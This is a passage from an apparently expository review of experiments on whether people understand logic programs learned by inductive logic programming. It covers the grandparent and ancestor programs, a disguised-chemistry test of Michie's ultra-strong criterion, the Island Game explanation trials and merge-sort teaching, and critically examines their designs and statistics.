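These definitions saved little text because each name appeared only twice in the rules. Readers also needed every definition to answer each question. The case for an invented predicate is much stronger for great-grandparent, where it reduces eight rules to three. A new concept probably helps readers only if it saves them more work than it takes to learn.

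### The short program that students found hardest

If length were the main obstacle, great-grandparent should have been the hardest program, at least for the students who saw all eight rules. Instead it had the highest average score. Ancestor had the lowest, although both its versions were fairly short. With the invented predicate, its two main rules are

```
p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Y).
p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), p(Z,Y).
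```

The second rule is recursive, meaning it uses `p` to define `p`. Suppose we want to know whether Jake is an ancestor of Sam. He is not Sam's parent, so the first rule fails. The second rule requires a child of Jake's who is an ancestor of Sam. Jake's son John is not Sam's parent either, so we apply the second rule again and look for a child of John's. John's son Harry is Sam's father, so the first rule succeeds, and Harry, John and Jake are all ancestors of Sam. If we had started with Jake's daughter Alice, we would have had to check all her descendants before trying John.

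A reader of the great-grandparent program knows from the start that it takes three steps. With the ancestor program, the number of steps depends on the people in the question, and the reader has to remember each unfinished question while answering the next. Textual complexity counts the recursive rule once, however many times the reader applies it. Schmid and colleagues expected this problem and chose ancestor because it is short but mentally demanding.

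Ancestor also always came last, so the students may have been tired or bored by then, although their average scores had risen over the first three programs. Even those who correctly named the relation averaged only 5.75, about a point less than on the other programs. Once they knew the relation, they could have looked for ancestors in the tree without using the recursive rule. This suggests that recursion was not the only problem, and that either the students were less careful or the questions were harder. Oddly, the best scores on ancestor came from students whose program had meaningless names and no invented predicate. The researchers planned another experiment that would vary the order of the programs.

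### Testing the definition

The main strength of the definition is that an experiment can settle disagreements about whether a program is comprehensible. But the result depends on who reads the program. The Imperial students answered most questions correctly whatever version they saw, and neither ordinary names nor the invented predicate helped them. The Osnabrück students, who had less experience, did benefit from ordinary names. Schmid and colleagues expected that beginners might show stronger or different effects. Researchers who report a program's comprehensibility therefore also have to describe the readers.

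Drawing new cases at random, as the definition requires, would cause more trouble. The family tree has 17 people, who form 272 ordered pairs, and only 16 of these pair a grandparent with a grandchild. In a random sample, someone who always answered "false" would be right about 94% of the time without reading the program. The researchers sensibly wrote their own questions instead, but the correct answer to four of the five true-or-false questions about grandparent was "true", so always answering "true" would also have scored well on those five. A test with equal numbers of each answer would have avoided both problems, though it would not have followed the definition.

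The experiment also departed from the definition's requirement that people classify new cases "without further sight" of the program. The students saw the program again on the page with the first question or the request for a name, though they could not return to a page once they had left it. In slides about the 2018 paper, Muggleton and colleagues define comprehensibility more simply as the proportion of correct answers people give after inspecting the program, which fits the experiment better.

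Research on ordinary reading tests suggests that it can matter whether readers keep the text while they answer. Guerrero and Wiley (2018), in *Effects of text availability and reasoning processes on test performance*, gave 96 students science texts and let half of them keep the texts during the test. These students did better on questions whose answers were in the text, but no better on questions that required inference. In a study of 107 students, Sedlmayr and Weissenbacher, in *Reading comprehension assessment for student selection*, found a correlation of only 0.34 between scores with and without the text. Only scores with the text were related to verbal intelligence and school language grades. The two kinds of test apparently measure somewhat different abilities.

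A second look may matter more for a logic program than for Guerrero and Wiley's science texts, even though questions about a program usually require inference. Readers can remember what a science text says in their own words, but it is much harder to remember which of `q1` and `q2` comes first in a rule, and a reader who forgets this cannot infer anything from the rule. Taking the rule away makes sense if the test is meant to show whether people have learned it. If they will always have the program in front of them, as a doctor with a printed checklist would, letting them keep it is more realistic. In either case they would need to keep the facts about the family, since few people could memorise 21 facts about pairs of two-letter codes.

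### Does naming a relation help people understand it?

The large difference between students who named `p` correctly and those who did not has at least three possible explanations. The name may help students answer, because once they realise that `p` means *grandparent*, they can use a concept they already have instead of tracing the rules. Students may instead find the name because they have understood the rules, perhaps while working through the questions, and Muggleton and colleagues accept this explanation. Or some students may be better at logic, or be trying harder, and so do well at both naming and answering.

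A wrong name could lead to wrong answers. A student who reads the grandparent program and decides that `p` means *grandfather* will wrongly deny that `p` holds between Mary and Jo, and will answer `p(X,bob)` with only Bill instead of Bill and Alice. They will answer the other five questions correctly. Students with a wrong name for grandparent averaged 5.04, which is about what this mistake would produce, although not all of them made it. But a student may have chosen the wrong name because they overlooked the rules that begin with `mother`, in which case that misreading would explain both the name and the score.

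The researchers also varied when students had to name `p`, which gave some evidence about cause and effect. If looking for a name helped, students who did it first should have scored higher, but in general they did not. This counts against the idea that merely being asked to name a program helps people understand it. A correct name may still help, because many students who looked for one got it wrong. Some students who were not asked to name the relation first may also have done so anyway, as several Imperial students had.

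A better test would give some readers the correct name and compare them with readers who were not given it. Psychologists have done this with other relations. *Structural Alignment and Linguistic Contrast Help Children Learn a Key Principle* describes an experiment in which Dessalegn and Landau showed four- and five-year-olds a square with two colours and asked them to pick it out from three squares. The children were right 57% of the time, but 79% of the time if they had heard a sentence such as "Red is on the left". A later study by Yuan and colleagues tracked children's eye movements and found that such sentences helped by directing their attention to where each colour was.

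Memory experiments with passages of text provide similar evidence. According to *Can a relational mindset boost analogical retrieval?*, Jamrozik found that if a passage named the relation it described, a later passage with the same relation was more likely to remind people of it. This happened even if the later passage did not name the relation.

These results make it plausible that a name can improve understanding if someone who already knows the relation supplies it, but usually nobody does this for invented predicates. In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models to name predicates in logic programs. When a grandparent rule contained a meaningless name for *parent*, six models suggested the right one. They did less well on harder cases. For example, only two recognised the predicate for the greatest common divisor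 in a set of mathematical rules. For rules about the structure of chemical compounds, Gentili and colleagues could not tell whether the suggested names were meaningful and thought an expert should decide. They asked 14 people to score the names for most of the programs, but did not test whether the names helped anyone use a program.

Even a correct name may raise C without making the program clearer. The students had known all four relations in the experiment since childhood, so once they recognised a relation, they could answer from memory and ignore the rules. A student who glanced at the misprinted grandfather rule and thought "grandfather" would not have noticed that the rule makes Matilda a grandfather. Schmid and colleagues wanted to test unfamiliar relations next, for which readers would have to rely on the program.

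## A made-up chemistry: the first test of whether a machine can teach its concept

The students who read the family programs already knew what a grandparent was, so their scores could not show whether a machine had taught them anything. Muggleton and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with a concept that looked new. They defined two quantities:

- *Unaided comprehension*, C(S,E), is the average accuracy of a group of people S on new cases after they have briefly studied a set of examples E.
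- *Machine-aided comprehension*, C(S,M(E)), is their average accuracy after they have briefly studied M(E), the program that a learning system M produced from the same examples.

Michie's ultra-strong criterion then means that the second number should be higher. The researchers wrote this as C(S,E) ≤ C(S,M(E)), which would also be true if the program taught nobody anything, but in the experiment they looked for a significant increase. They also wanted to show that people could not find the rule by themselves, which Michie had not required.

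### Grandparents disguised as substances

The students had to imagine that they worked in a laboratory and had tested 17 substances, called `aa`, `ab` and so on, for two reactions. They had a list of 21 facts such as `q1(ab,ac)`, which meant that the first reaction turns `ab` into `ac`. They also had ten test results showing whether the reaction or chain of reactions from one substance to another was exothermic, meaning it released energy as light or heat.

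The 17 substances stood for the 17 members of the family tree from the first experiment. The reaction `q1` stood for *father*, `q2` stood for *mother*, and a pair was exothermic if the first substance was a grandparent of the second. Nobody could use what they knew about families unless they recognized the family relations behind the chemistry, and knowing real chemistry would not have helped.

Metagol learned four rules from these data. Muggleton and colleagues print this one first:

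```
exothermic(X,Y) :- q1(X,Z), q1(Z,Y).
```

The other three have the same form and cover the remaining combinations, which are `q1` then `q2`, `q2` then `q1`, and `q2` twice. So a pair is exothermic if any chain of two reactions leads from the first substance to the second. The program contains no invented predicate, so the students did not have to work out what one meant.

The table lists the ten test results. The students did not see the last column, which follows from the 21 facts.

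| Pair | Exothermic? | Reactions from the first to the second |
|---|---|---|
| `ac`, `an` | yes | `q2`, `q1` |
| `aa`, `al` | yes | `q2`, `q1` |
| `ab`, `ag` | yes | `q1`, `q2` |
| `ae`, `ap` | yes | `q1`, `q1` |
| `aa`, `ag` | yes | `q2`, `q2` |
| `ad`, `ai` | no | `q1` |
| `aj`, `ap` | no | `q1` |
| `ab`, `aq` | no | `q1`, `q1`, `q1` |
| `aa`, `ab` | no | none |
| `an`, `ac` | no | none in this direction |

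The examples are enough to find the rule. The positive examples include all four combinations of two reactions, and the negative examples rule out chains of one or three reactions and chains that run backwards.

Metagol probably had an easier problem than the students. It builds rules only from templates, and all four of these rules fit the *chain* template. With two reactions, that template allows only four rules without recursion or an invented predicate, and the correct program consists of all four. The instructions told the students that chains of reactions might matter, but not how long the chains were.

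### What the students did

The experiment took about 20 minutes during a lecture at the University of Osnabrück in December 2016. The 43 participants were cognitive science undergraduates who knew Prolog and logic well but had not studied ILP. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups.

The 22 students in the first group studied the facts and the test results without the rules. They tried to describe the concept in Prolog or in ordinary language, and answered seven questions like those in the family experiment. Then they saw Metagol's rules and answered seven more.

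The 21 students in the second group first did an unrelated task meant to take as much time and effort as the first group's attempt to find the rule. They then saw Metagol's rules and took only the second test.

Only 13 of the 22 students in the first group wrote down a rule at all, and only one of them got it right. That student also answered every question in both tests correctly, and the researchers left this student out of the averages:

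| Group | Score out of 7 after the examples | Score out of 7 after the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for the rule first (21 students) | 1.76 | 5.24 |
| Did an unrelated task first (21 students) | no test | 4.33 |

### Which comparison to trust

The fairest comparison is between each group's first test, because students were assigned to groups at random and neither group had yet answered questions about these substances. Students who had studied only the examples averaged 1.76 out of seven, and students who had read the rules averaged 4.33, so the explanatory effect is 2.57 points. Judging by the published means and standard deviations, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments.

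Leaving out the successful student makes this comparison slightly unfair. The second group may also have contained someone who could have found the rule from the examples, but nobody could identify and remove that person. Including the successful student raises the first group's average to 2.00 and reduces the effect to 2.33 points, which is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

Muggleton and colleagues instead report a significance test for the first group's improvement from 1.76 to 5.24. This gain of 3.48 points includes the effect of practice, since by the second test these students had spent longer with the material, tried to find a rule and answered seven similar questions. The gain is the sum of the 2.57 points above and the 0.91 points by which the first group outscored the second after both had read the rules.

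The researchers had predicted that the two groups would do equally well after reading the rules, and the difference of 0.91 was not significant (p = 0.119). But with so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of about a point. Looking for a rule first may well make it easier to understand the answer. In a 2025 paper, Muggleton and colleagues define the explanatory effect using two separate random groups, which excludes the effect of practice.

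### Why the first score was so low

The students who had only the examples did worse than guessing, which would average about three out of seven. One likely reason is that they could answer "don't know", which earned no points. In the family experiment, the researchers had excluded students who gave this answer to more than half of the questions, but here they excluded nobody for it. If everyone had had to choose an answer, both groups would probably have scored higher, but those with only the examples would have gained more, making the effect smaller.

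Wrong rules can also lead to scores below chance. One student wrote that a pair is exothermic if `q2` and then `q1` leads from the first substance to the second. This is one of the four correct rules. Another wrote, in effect, that every pair is exothermic unless `q1` leads directly from the first substance to the second or the two substances react to form the same product. The first student's rule fits seven of the ten test results, and the second student's fits eight.

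If the questions matched the seven that the researchers published for *grandparent*, a student who perfectly applied the first rule, which is correct but incomplete, would score only two. A student who applied the second rule would score six, more than the average student who had read Metagol's rules, because the second rule accepts almost everything and four of the five true-or-false answers are "true". The test therefore can't reliably distinguish people who have the right concept from people who have one that is much too broad. This flaw doesn't account for the difference between the groups, since the students who had only the examples evidently gained little from it, but a few more questions with the answer "false" would have made the scores more informative.

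### Following a rule and understanding it

As in the family experiment, the students could probably look at the rules during at least part of the test. The researchers say they presented the chemistry rules in a similar way, but they don't explicitly say in the article that the rules stayed in view.

If so, the students could have answered by looking things up. To check whether `ab` and `ag` are exothermic, a student finds `q1(ab,ac)` and `q2(ac,ag)` in the list and sees that one of the rules covers `q1` followed by `q2`. A student can answer every question this way without noticing that the four rules together mean "two reactions in a row". But if they had done this, students who had passed a Prolog course should have scored close to seven, and the second group got more than a third of the questions wrong. Many of them evidently did not even follow the rules accurately.

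The students could have shown that they understood the concept by describing it in their own words after reading the rules, but the researchers asked the first group for a description only before they saw the rules. In the family experiment, the researchers had asked for a name for each relation. The same question here could have revealed whether anyone had recognized the grandparent relation.

It is debatable whether the ultra-strong criterion requires this kind of understanding. Muggleton and colleagues state Michie's criterion only in terms of teaching and performance. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) interprets it as also requiring that the user be made to understand the hypotheses and their consequences. A measurement of performance is easier to agree on, which is surely part of the criterion's appeal, but it doesn't establish what the person has learned.

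*Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* (Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai, 2020) calls a model "explainable" if an expert understands what it says and how to apply it to new cases. It is "explained" only if the expert also accepts it because it fits what is known about the subject. Kepler's laws of planetary motion, for example, were at first only explainable, because no one had a theory of why they held. The chemistry rules could also only be explainable, because the disguise that kept out prior knowledge left the students with no theory of the substances that could explain why the rule was true.

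This matters most for machines that are meant to contribute to science. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that such systems should aim to be ultra-strong learners, because a discovery should improve what human scientists understand and can do. A chemist who could only look up pairs in a list of rules would gain little from the discovery.

### Is it a first demonstration?

Muggleton and colleagues call the result "a world first demonstration" of ultra-strong machine learning, and later papers repeat the claim, including one by Ai and colleagues and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. Earlier experiments, such as the one Huysmans and colleagues ran with business students, had also asked people to apply learned models. But they compared one format with another and had no group that studied only the data. The claim to be first seems fair if it is limited to one concept,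 one small group of Prolog students and a few minutes of study.

Metagol's only part in the teaching was to find the rules, which the researchers then showed to the students. Apart from the names, these are the same four rules that the researchers had used for *grandparent* in the family experiment. A person who knew the concept could have written the same text, with the same effect. The experiment shows that reading the rules helps, which is all the criterion requires, but it can't show that a machine teaches as well as a person would.

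A good human teacher would probably have written something like "Two reactions lead from the first substance to the second", which is shorter than four rules and needs no knowledge of Prolog. The experiment did not include a group that read such a sentence. Muggleton and colleagues included explanations written by experts in their 2025 trial, but on a different task.

The result also depends on Metagol having found the correct rules. The researchers note that the prediction holds only when machine learning is effective. Students who carefully followed a wrong program would have given wrong answers, and might have been more confident in them than before.

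### Readers who don't know Prolog

All 43 students could already read the notation. A doctor or a chemist would have to learn it first, and might do no better with the rules than with the examples. The experiments therefore show that people who already know the notation can understand and apply rules learned by ILP. Schmid, in *Inductive Programming as Approach to Comprehensible Machine Learning*, cites them as evidence that humans can do so, which is too broad a claim.

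The researchers knew about this gap and reported in their 2018 article that they were already running an experiment in which people with no background in logic or programming received the Prolog problems translated into natural language. It does not seem to have been published. In *Reconciling Knowledge-Based and Data-Driven AI for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, Schmid (2021) lists later trials of explanations, including one with 190 participants, but not this experiment. Ai and colleagues did put learned rules into plain language for members of the public in their trials, but these rules were about how to win a game.

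### Concepts that are hard to find and easy to use

Based on the experiment, Muggleton and colleagues suggest that there is a class of relational concepts that people find hard to work out from examples but easy to understand once someone states them. They think a better account of this class could be useful for teaching.

If such concepts are common, machine teaching is most useful for them. People don't need help with a rule they can easily find themselves, and the machine's text doesn't help them if they still can't apply the rule after reading it, as with Quinlan's chess tree.

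The experiment is weaker evidence than it may appear for the researchers' conclusion that the chemistry is too complex for people to learn the concept from examples. One student did learn it, and nine wrote down no rule. Everyone had only part of a 20-minute session, whereas Jane Mitchell, the data analyst who found the rule for illegal chess positions, needed two days.

The concept is also one that nearly everybody learns as a child. The students found it hard because they saw it as a list of two-letter codes and had to search for the middle substance of every chain. If the researchers had drawn the same 21 facts as a diagram, with an arrow for each reaction, many more students would probably have noticed that the exothermic pairs were two arrows apart. Whether a concept belongs to this class therefore depends on how the examples are presented and how long people have to study them, as well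 as on the concept itself.

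## The Island Game: when a learned rule helps or harms its reader

The chemistry students did much better after reading Metagol's rules, but a correct rule may not always help its reader. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai and colleagues tested whether reading a correct rule can leave people worse at a task than studying on their own. They chose a game in which a player can sometimes win in one move and sometimes needs three, so the rules for winning ranged from almost trivial to fairly long.

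The study measured the explanatory effect, E_ex = C_ex − C, where C_ex is the average accuracy of people who studied an explanation based on the learned program and C is that of people who studied only the examples. The program is *beneficial* to a group if the effect is positive and *harmful* if it is negative.

"Harmful" here means only that people perform worse. In the house-price experiments, people who trusted the formula for the unusual apartments made mistakes because the formula was wrong. In this game, the rules were correct, and a player who applied them perfectly would have won every test position.

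### Noughts and crosses in disguise

The researchers began with ordinary noughts and crosses. They ran three trials, with undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They found no consistent effect. Most participants played reasonably well before the training, which left the adults little room to improve. The researchers thought the pupils had received more information than they could take in.

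They then designed the Island Game, which has three islands with three territories each. Every territory contains one or more resources, such as water or fish. Two players take turns claiming territories, and the winner is the first to hold a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

The nine territories correspond to the nine squares of noughts and crosses. The three islands correspond to the rows and five resources to the columns and diagonals, which accounts for all eight winning lines. Every position has the same legal moves and the same best move as its counterpart, but players can no longer spot a threat by looking for two marks in a line. Like the invented substances in the chemistry experiment, the disguise is meant to stop people from using what they already know.

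### How MIPlain learned to win

The learning program, MIPlain, is a variant of an earlier program, MIGO. Hocquette and Muggleton (2019) describe how MIGO learns by playing in *Can Meta-Interpretive Learning outperform Deep Reinforcement Learning of Evaluable Game strategies?* MIGO starts with only the rules for making legal moves and recognising a won or drawn board. Its opponent never makes a mistake and could always force a draw from an empty board, so each game begins after both players have made one move.

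If MIGO wins, all its moves must have been good ones, because a player who gives up a winning position against a perfect opponent never gets it back. MIGO can therefore use every move of a won game as a positive example. It first learns a rule for winning in one move, then uses that rule to define a win in two moves, and so on. It needed fewer games to learn to play well than several other programs, including one based on MENACE, a noughts-and-crosses learner that Michie designed in the 1960s using matchboxes and coloured beads.

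MIPlain also goes back over games it has drawn or lost to find negative examples, and it prefers programs that take less computation to run. The most important change is an additional predicate, `number_of_pairs`. A pair is two of a player's marks on a line whose third square is empty. With this predicate, MIPlain learned the following program for player X, shown here with more descriptive names and without one redundant condition:

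```
wins_in_one(Now,Next) :- move(Now,Next), won(Next).

wins_in_two(Now,Next) :- move(Now,Next), double_threat(Next).
double_threat(Board) :- number_of_pairs(Board,x,2), number_of_pairs(Board,o,0).

wins_in_three(Now,Next) :- move(Now,Next), single_threat(Next).
single_threat(Board) :- number_of_pairs(Board,x,1), opponent_replies(Board).
opponent_replies(Board) :- move(Board,Next), threat_blocked(Next).
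threat_blocked(Board) :- number_of_pairs(Board,x,0), two_moves_left(Board).
two_moves_left(Board) :- wins_in_two(Board,Next).
```

Each line is a clause. The first means that X wins at once by moving from the board `Now` to `Next` if X has won on `Next`. For a win in two moves, X must reach a board with exactly two pairs for X and none for O. O then cannot win on the next turn and can block only one of X's pairs.

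For a win in three moves, X first makes exactly one pair. O has to block it, which leaves X with no pairs, and X must then be able to win in two moves. Suppose we number the squares from 1 to 9 along each row from the top left, with X on 1, O on 2, and X to move. X takes 7, which makes a pair with 1, so O has to take 4. X then takes 5, which makes one pair with 1 and another with 7. O has no pair, because 2 and 4 don't share a line. O can block only one of X's pairs, so X completes the other and wins.

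Making a pair is not enough by itself. If X starts with 9 instead of 7, it also makes a pair with 1, but O blocks that pair by taking the centre, which gives O a pair of its own. X then has to block, and the game ends in a draw if both sides continue to play well.

### From a program to comments on a board

The players never saw this program. In training they saw a position with two possible moves, chose one, and learned which was right. Players in the machine-aided group also saw pictures of how the game could continue after each move, with a short comment under each picture.

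Ai and colleagues give an example for a win in three moves. The right move comes with comments that the player now has one pair, on Island 3, then that the opponent has stopped the player from completing the island, and finally that the player has two pairs, one of water and one of fish, while the opponent has none. The comments on the wrong move are "Not enough pair(s)". The researchers translated the learned rules into this text and adjusted it by hand.

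Players therefore had to work out the general rule from comments on particular boards, whereas the chemistry students had read the rules themselves. The comments also came with pictures, a contrast between a good and a bad move, and a look at later positions. The self-learning group had none of this, so the experiment can't show which part of the explanation made a difference.

### How long a rule can be

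Ai and colleagues proposed that a learned program helps people only if it falls within a "cognitive window", an idea related to Michie's human window. The window limits both how much people have to learn and how much mental work they need to apply the program.

The limit on learning rests on the assumption that people search through possible programs for one that fits what they have seen. Suppose everyone in a group H can understand at most *n* clauses of a program P. The researchers' bound on the number of programs that the group can search is

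B(P,H) = mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

where *m* is the number of templates for a clause, *p* is the number of predicates, and *j* is the largest number of conditions in a clause. The formula comes from counting choices. To write one clause, a learner picks one of *m* templates and fills up to 1 + *j* places, one before the "if" sign and the others after it, with any of *p* predicates. This gives m × p¹⁺ʲ possible clauses, and a program with *n* clauses requires the same choice *n* times.

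For the Island Game the researchers used four templates, at most two conditions per clause, and two predicates, `move` and `number_of_pairs`. There are then 4 × 2³ = 32 possible clauses. They estimated that students could learn four clauses, so the bound for students is

4⁴ × 2¹² = 1,048,576 programs.

For the online participants they estimated only two clauses, which gives a bound of 1,024. The rule for winning in three moves has five clauses of its own and uses the two clauses for winning in two moves. With seven clauses, the number of possible programs is

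4⁷ × 2²¹ = 34,359,738,368,

or about 34 billion, far above either bound. The researchers conjectured that the explanatory effect is negative whenever a program's search space exceeds the group's bound.

These large numbers make the limit look more informative than it is. Both sides of the comparison use the same templates and predicates, so the program exceeds the bound exactly when it has more than *n* clauses. In practice, the limit is a count of clauses, much like the proxy measures researchers use for trees and rule sets. It improves on them because the acceptable number depends on the readers, but someone has to test the readers to find that number.

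The family experiment suggests that counting clauses can mislead here too. Students did best on great-grandparent, although one version of that program had eight clauses, twice the estimated limit for students. They already knew the relation, and all eight clauses had the same form, so they didn't have to learn each one separately.

It is also unclear why a rule that is too long should make people play worse rather than just fail to help. Ai and colleagues suggest that players learned only a fraction of it. In the example above, a player who remembers only "make one pair" has four moves to choose from. Square 9 gives up the win, but the other three win, so this player would do better than someone who chose at random. A half-remembered rule does harm only if it replaces something that worked better, such as looking ahead carefully.

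Players might also have mixed up the rules. Someone who has just learned to look for two pairs will not find them at the start of a three-move win, because X has only one mark on the board and can make at most one pair. The researchers could have tested this by teaching some people only the three-move rule.

### How much work a rule must save

The other limit concerns the effort of applying a rule that someone has already learned. Ai and colleagues estimate this effort by adding up the size of everything that the program evaluates on the way to an answer:

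- A variable costs 1, and so does the final "true" or "false".
- A constant costs as many points as it has characters.
- A predicate with its arguments costs 1 plus the cost of the arguments.

A board has nine squares, each of which contains `x`, `o` or `e` for empty, so it costs 9 for the squares and 1 for the predicate that holds them together, or 10 in total. The researchers work through a single move from this board:

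```
x x o
e x e
o e o
```

| What the program evaluates | Cost |
|---|---|
| The question: which board can X reach from this one? | 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 |
| The answer: X can reach the board with a mark in the middle of the bottom row | 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 |
| "True" | 1 |
| Total | 34 |

This move happens to complete the middle column. If a program has to try several moves before it finds the right one, each attempt adds to the total.

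The researchers compare the effort of following the learned rule with the effort of solving the same problem using as few basic predicates as possible. To win at noughts and crosses, a player needs only `move` and `won`, the predicates in MIGO's winning rules. The researchers conjecture that an explanation helps only if its rule takes less effort than this basic solution. If following the rule takes as much effort as working out the answer directly, people will make just as many mistakes.

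For a win in two moves, MIGO's rule, which Hocquette and Muggleton give in three clauses, requires X to make a move after which O can't win immediately and can't stop X from winning immediately. In the earlier example, four squares are empty after X takes the centre. To check the rule, a reader has to imagine O in each of those squares and then look for a winning reply among the remaining three, which could take as many as 16 imagined boards. To check MIPlain's rule, the reader looks at the eight lines of a single board and counts the pairs.

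For a win in one move, MIPlain and MIGO have the same rule, so there is no saving and the conjecture predicts no benefit.

However, the measure treats `number_of_pairs` as a single step and leaves out the work of counting. In the Island Game, players have to count pairs by comparing symbols on different islands, although the training examples showed the relevant symbols in bold. A researcher could make almost any rule look easy to apply by moving the difficult part into a basic predicate. To apply this limit to people, we would need to know how quickly and accurately they can use each predicate.

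### One group improved on two-move wins and got worse on three-move wins

Everyone in the Island Game trials first learned the rules of the game and what a pair was, then played a practice game against a computer that moved at random. They then tried to find the best move in 15 positions, five for each length of win. After nine training positions, they were tested again on the same 15 positions, rotated or flipped. Because the self-learning group also knew about pairs, the concept that makes MIPlain's rules short, the experiment tested whether it helps to show people how to use them. Explanations might have made a bigger difference if the self-learning group had not known about pairs.

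The researchers recruited 90 people through Mechanical Turk. They compared scores for only the 58 whose first test results were within one standard deviation of the average. Each group had 29 people.

| | Win in one move | Win in two moves | Win in three moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses in the rule | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Cheaper than the basic solution? | no | yes | yes |
| Effect that the window allows | none or negative | positive | negative |
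| Result with explanations | no significant benefit | better than self-learning (p = 0.028) | performance fell (p = 0.005) |

The two groups had started at about the same level on each type of position. For three-move wins, the reported result seems to compare the machine-aided group's scores before and after the explanations. By the researchers' definition, a harmful effect requires a comparison with the self-learning group, because both groups might have become worse through tiredness. According to the abstract, though, people given the explanations did significantly worse than those who learned without help.

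The evidence for a benefit is weaker than the evidence for harm. The researchers made at least three comparisons, one for each type of position, and a common correction for multiple comparisons would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. The fall on three-move wins would still be significant, but the gain on two-move wins would not.

Leaving out the best and worst players was reasonable, because people who already play perfectly can't improve, and some of the lowest scorers may have struggled with the website. The researchers chose whom to exclude by their scores before the training, so the exclusions shouldn't have favoured either group. But they removed more than a third of the participants, and we can learn little from the results about how explanations affect strong players or people who find the game very difficult.

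The researchers also tried the Island Game with 13 people from a course at the University of Bamberg. Several others left during the experiment, and after the same kind of selection, seven people remained in the machine-aided group and only two in the self-learning group. They found no significant effect, but with so few people they probably would have found none even if the explanations worked. They tested five groups of participants on the two versions of the game and found significant effects in one.

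### What players could say about their moves

The limits of two and four clauses came from players' written answers. Thirty of the online participants and all 13 students described the strategy behind six of their moves in the final test. The researchers graded each description from 0 to 4 by how well it matched MIPlain's rule. For a two-move win, "This move gives me a pair" scored 1. To score 4, a player had to explain why the move worked, for instance that the opponent could not win in one turn and could block only one of two pairs.

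Players who could describe a strategy well usually chose the right move. In the online machine-aided group, all eight good descriptions of a one-move win accompanied a correct move, as did four of the 16 poor ones. For two-move wins, nine of the 23 descriptions from students who had seen explanations were good, as was one of the nine from students who had not. But only nine students wrote the 23 descriptions, so one or two articulate people could account for much of the difference. Online, two of 37 descriptions were good with explanations and one of 33 without. The online answers give little reason to think that the explanations enabled people to state the rule, even though they seem to have helped people play two-move wins.

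In 86 attempts, nobody gave a good description of a three-move win. The researchers therefore counted how many of the rule's four conditions about pairs each answer mentioned. Online participants rarely mentioned more than one, and students rarely more than two. In MIPlain's program, the first of these conditions is in the second clause for three-move wins and the next is in the fourth. The researchers presumably based their limits of two and four clauses on these positions.

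Written descriptions are a questionable way to measure what people can learn. About half of the online participants who wrote them were in the self-learning group and had never seen MIPlain's explanations, so they had no reason to mention its conditions. The researchers also preferred to ask about moves that were wrong or slow, which probably made players look less capable than they were. People can also follow a strategy they cannot put into words, as Michie found with specialists. Online participants in both groups chose the right move in about half of the three-move positions they were asked to describe, but they gave no good descriptions.

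The limits also come from the same trials whose results they are meant to explain. Participants described three-move wins poorly, so the researchers inferred that seven clauses were too many. They then used this limit to account for the harm done by explanations of three-move wins. Both findings might just show that three-move wins are hard. A real test would measure the limit on one task and use it to predict the result on another, with new participants. Ai and colleagues summarise the harmful result on a poster by saying that people could remember at most four clauses. That was the students' limit, but the significant result came from the online group. Seven clauses exceed both groups' limits, so the mistake doesn't change the prediction.

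### A test of the two limits

A simpler account fits all three results about as well as the cognitive window does. In this account, players needed no help to win in one move, could learn something useful and manageable about winning in two, and were given too much information about winning in three. The cognitive window defines these boundaries more precisely, but the trials used only three rules and so could not test whether the boundaries are correct.

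The evidence for the limit on mental work is especially weak. The only rule that didn't save work was the one for winning in one move, which is to make a move that wins. Ai and colleagues take its lack of benefit as confirmation that a rule doesn't help if it takes too much work to apply, but this rule takes the least work of the three, and anyone who can play the game already knows it.

MIGO's rule for winning in two moves would be a much better test. It has three clauses, so it is within the estimated limit for students, and it is correct, but it saves no work because it is itself the basic solution. The experiment had no group that received explanations based on this rule. If such a group did no better than students who taught themselves, while students with MIPlain's version improved, this would be good evidence that a rule has to provide a shortcut to help.

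Even if both limits are right, staying within them does not guarantee a benefit, because the conjecture covers only when an explanation will harm people or fail to help them. A two-clause rule that saves work could still be useless if the translation is confusing or the reader isn't interested. In a later talk, *Effects of explaining machine-learned logic programs for human comprehension and discovery* (2023), Ai nevertheless equates satisfying the window with a beneficial effect. Ai is more careful in a doctoral thesis, *Effects of machine-learned logic theories on human comprehension in machine-human teaching*, and calls the theoretical work "preliminary".

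The harmful result still matters for claims about ILP because it gives a reason to doubt the common assumption, which the talk criticises, that people can understand logic programs. The program in the trial was correct and only a few short lines long, and people had pictures and plain English to help them. The researchers suggested that people might cope better with a long strategy if a teacher divided it into short parts and explained the simplest first. Ai and colleagues later tested this by teaching people to sort.

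## Sorting fruit by weight: the order in which concepts are taught

After the Island Game, Ai and colleagues tested whether the order of two lessons affects how well people learn to sort objects (*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*). They based the lessons on merge sort, which has one part that is easy to teach separately.

### Merge sort on a short list

Merge sort repeatedly combines short lists that are already in order. To merge two lists, we compare their first items, move the smaller one to the end of a new list, and continue until one list is empty. Whatever is left in the other list goes on the end. In the version that Ai and colleagues used, each number starts as a list of its own:

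| | Lists |
|---|---|
| Start | 4 / 6 / 5 / 2 / 3 / 1 |
| After round 1 | 4, 6 / 2, 5 / 1, 3 |
| After round 2 | 2, 4, 5, 6 / 1, 3 |
| After round 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

To merge "4, 6" with "2, 5" in the second round, we compare 4 with 2 and take 2, compare 4 with 5 and take 4, then compare 6 with 5 and take 5, which leaves 6. The whole sort takes nine comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 15.

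A version of Metagol that looks for programs with low running costs learned a three-clause rule for merging. It then needed only three more clauses for sorting, shown here with more descriptive names:

```
sort(Now,End) :- merge_two(Now,Next), sort(Next,End).
sort(Now,End) :- collect_merged(Now,Next), sort(Next,End).
sort(Now,End) :- one_list_left(Now,Next), one_list_left(Next,End).
```

The first clause of the sorting program merges two lists, the second collects the merged lists for another round, and the third stops when only one list is left. Without the merging rule, the program has five clauses, because it also has to take two lists apart, compare their items and add the leftovers.

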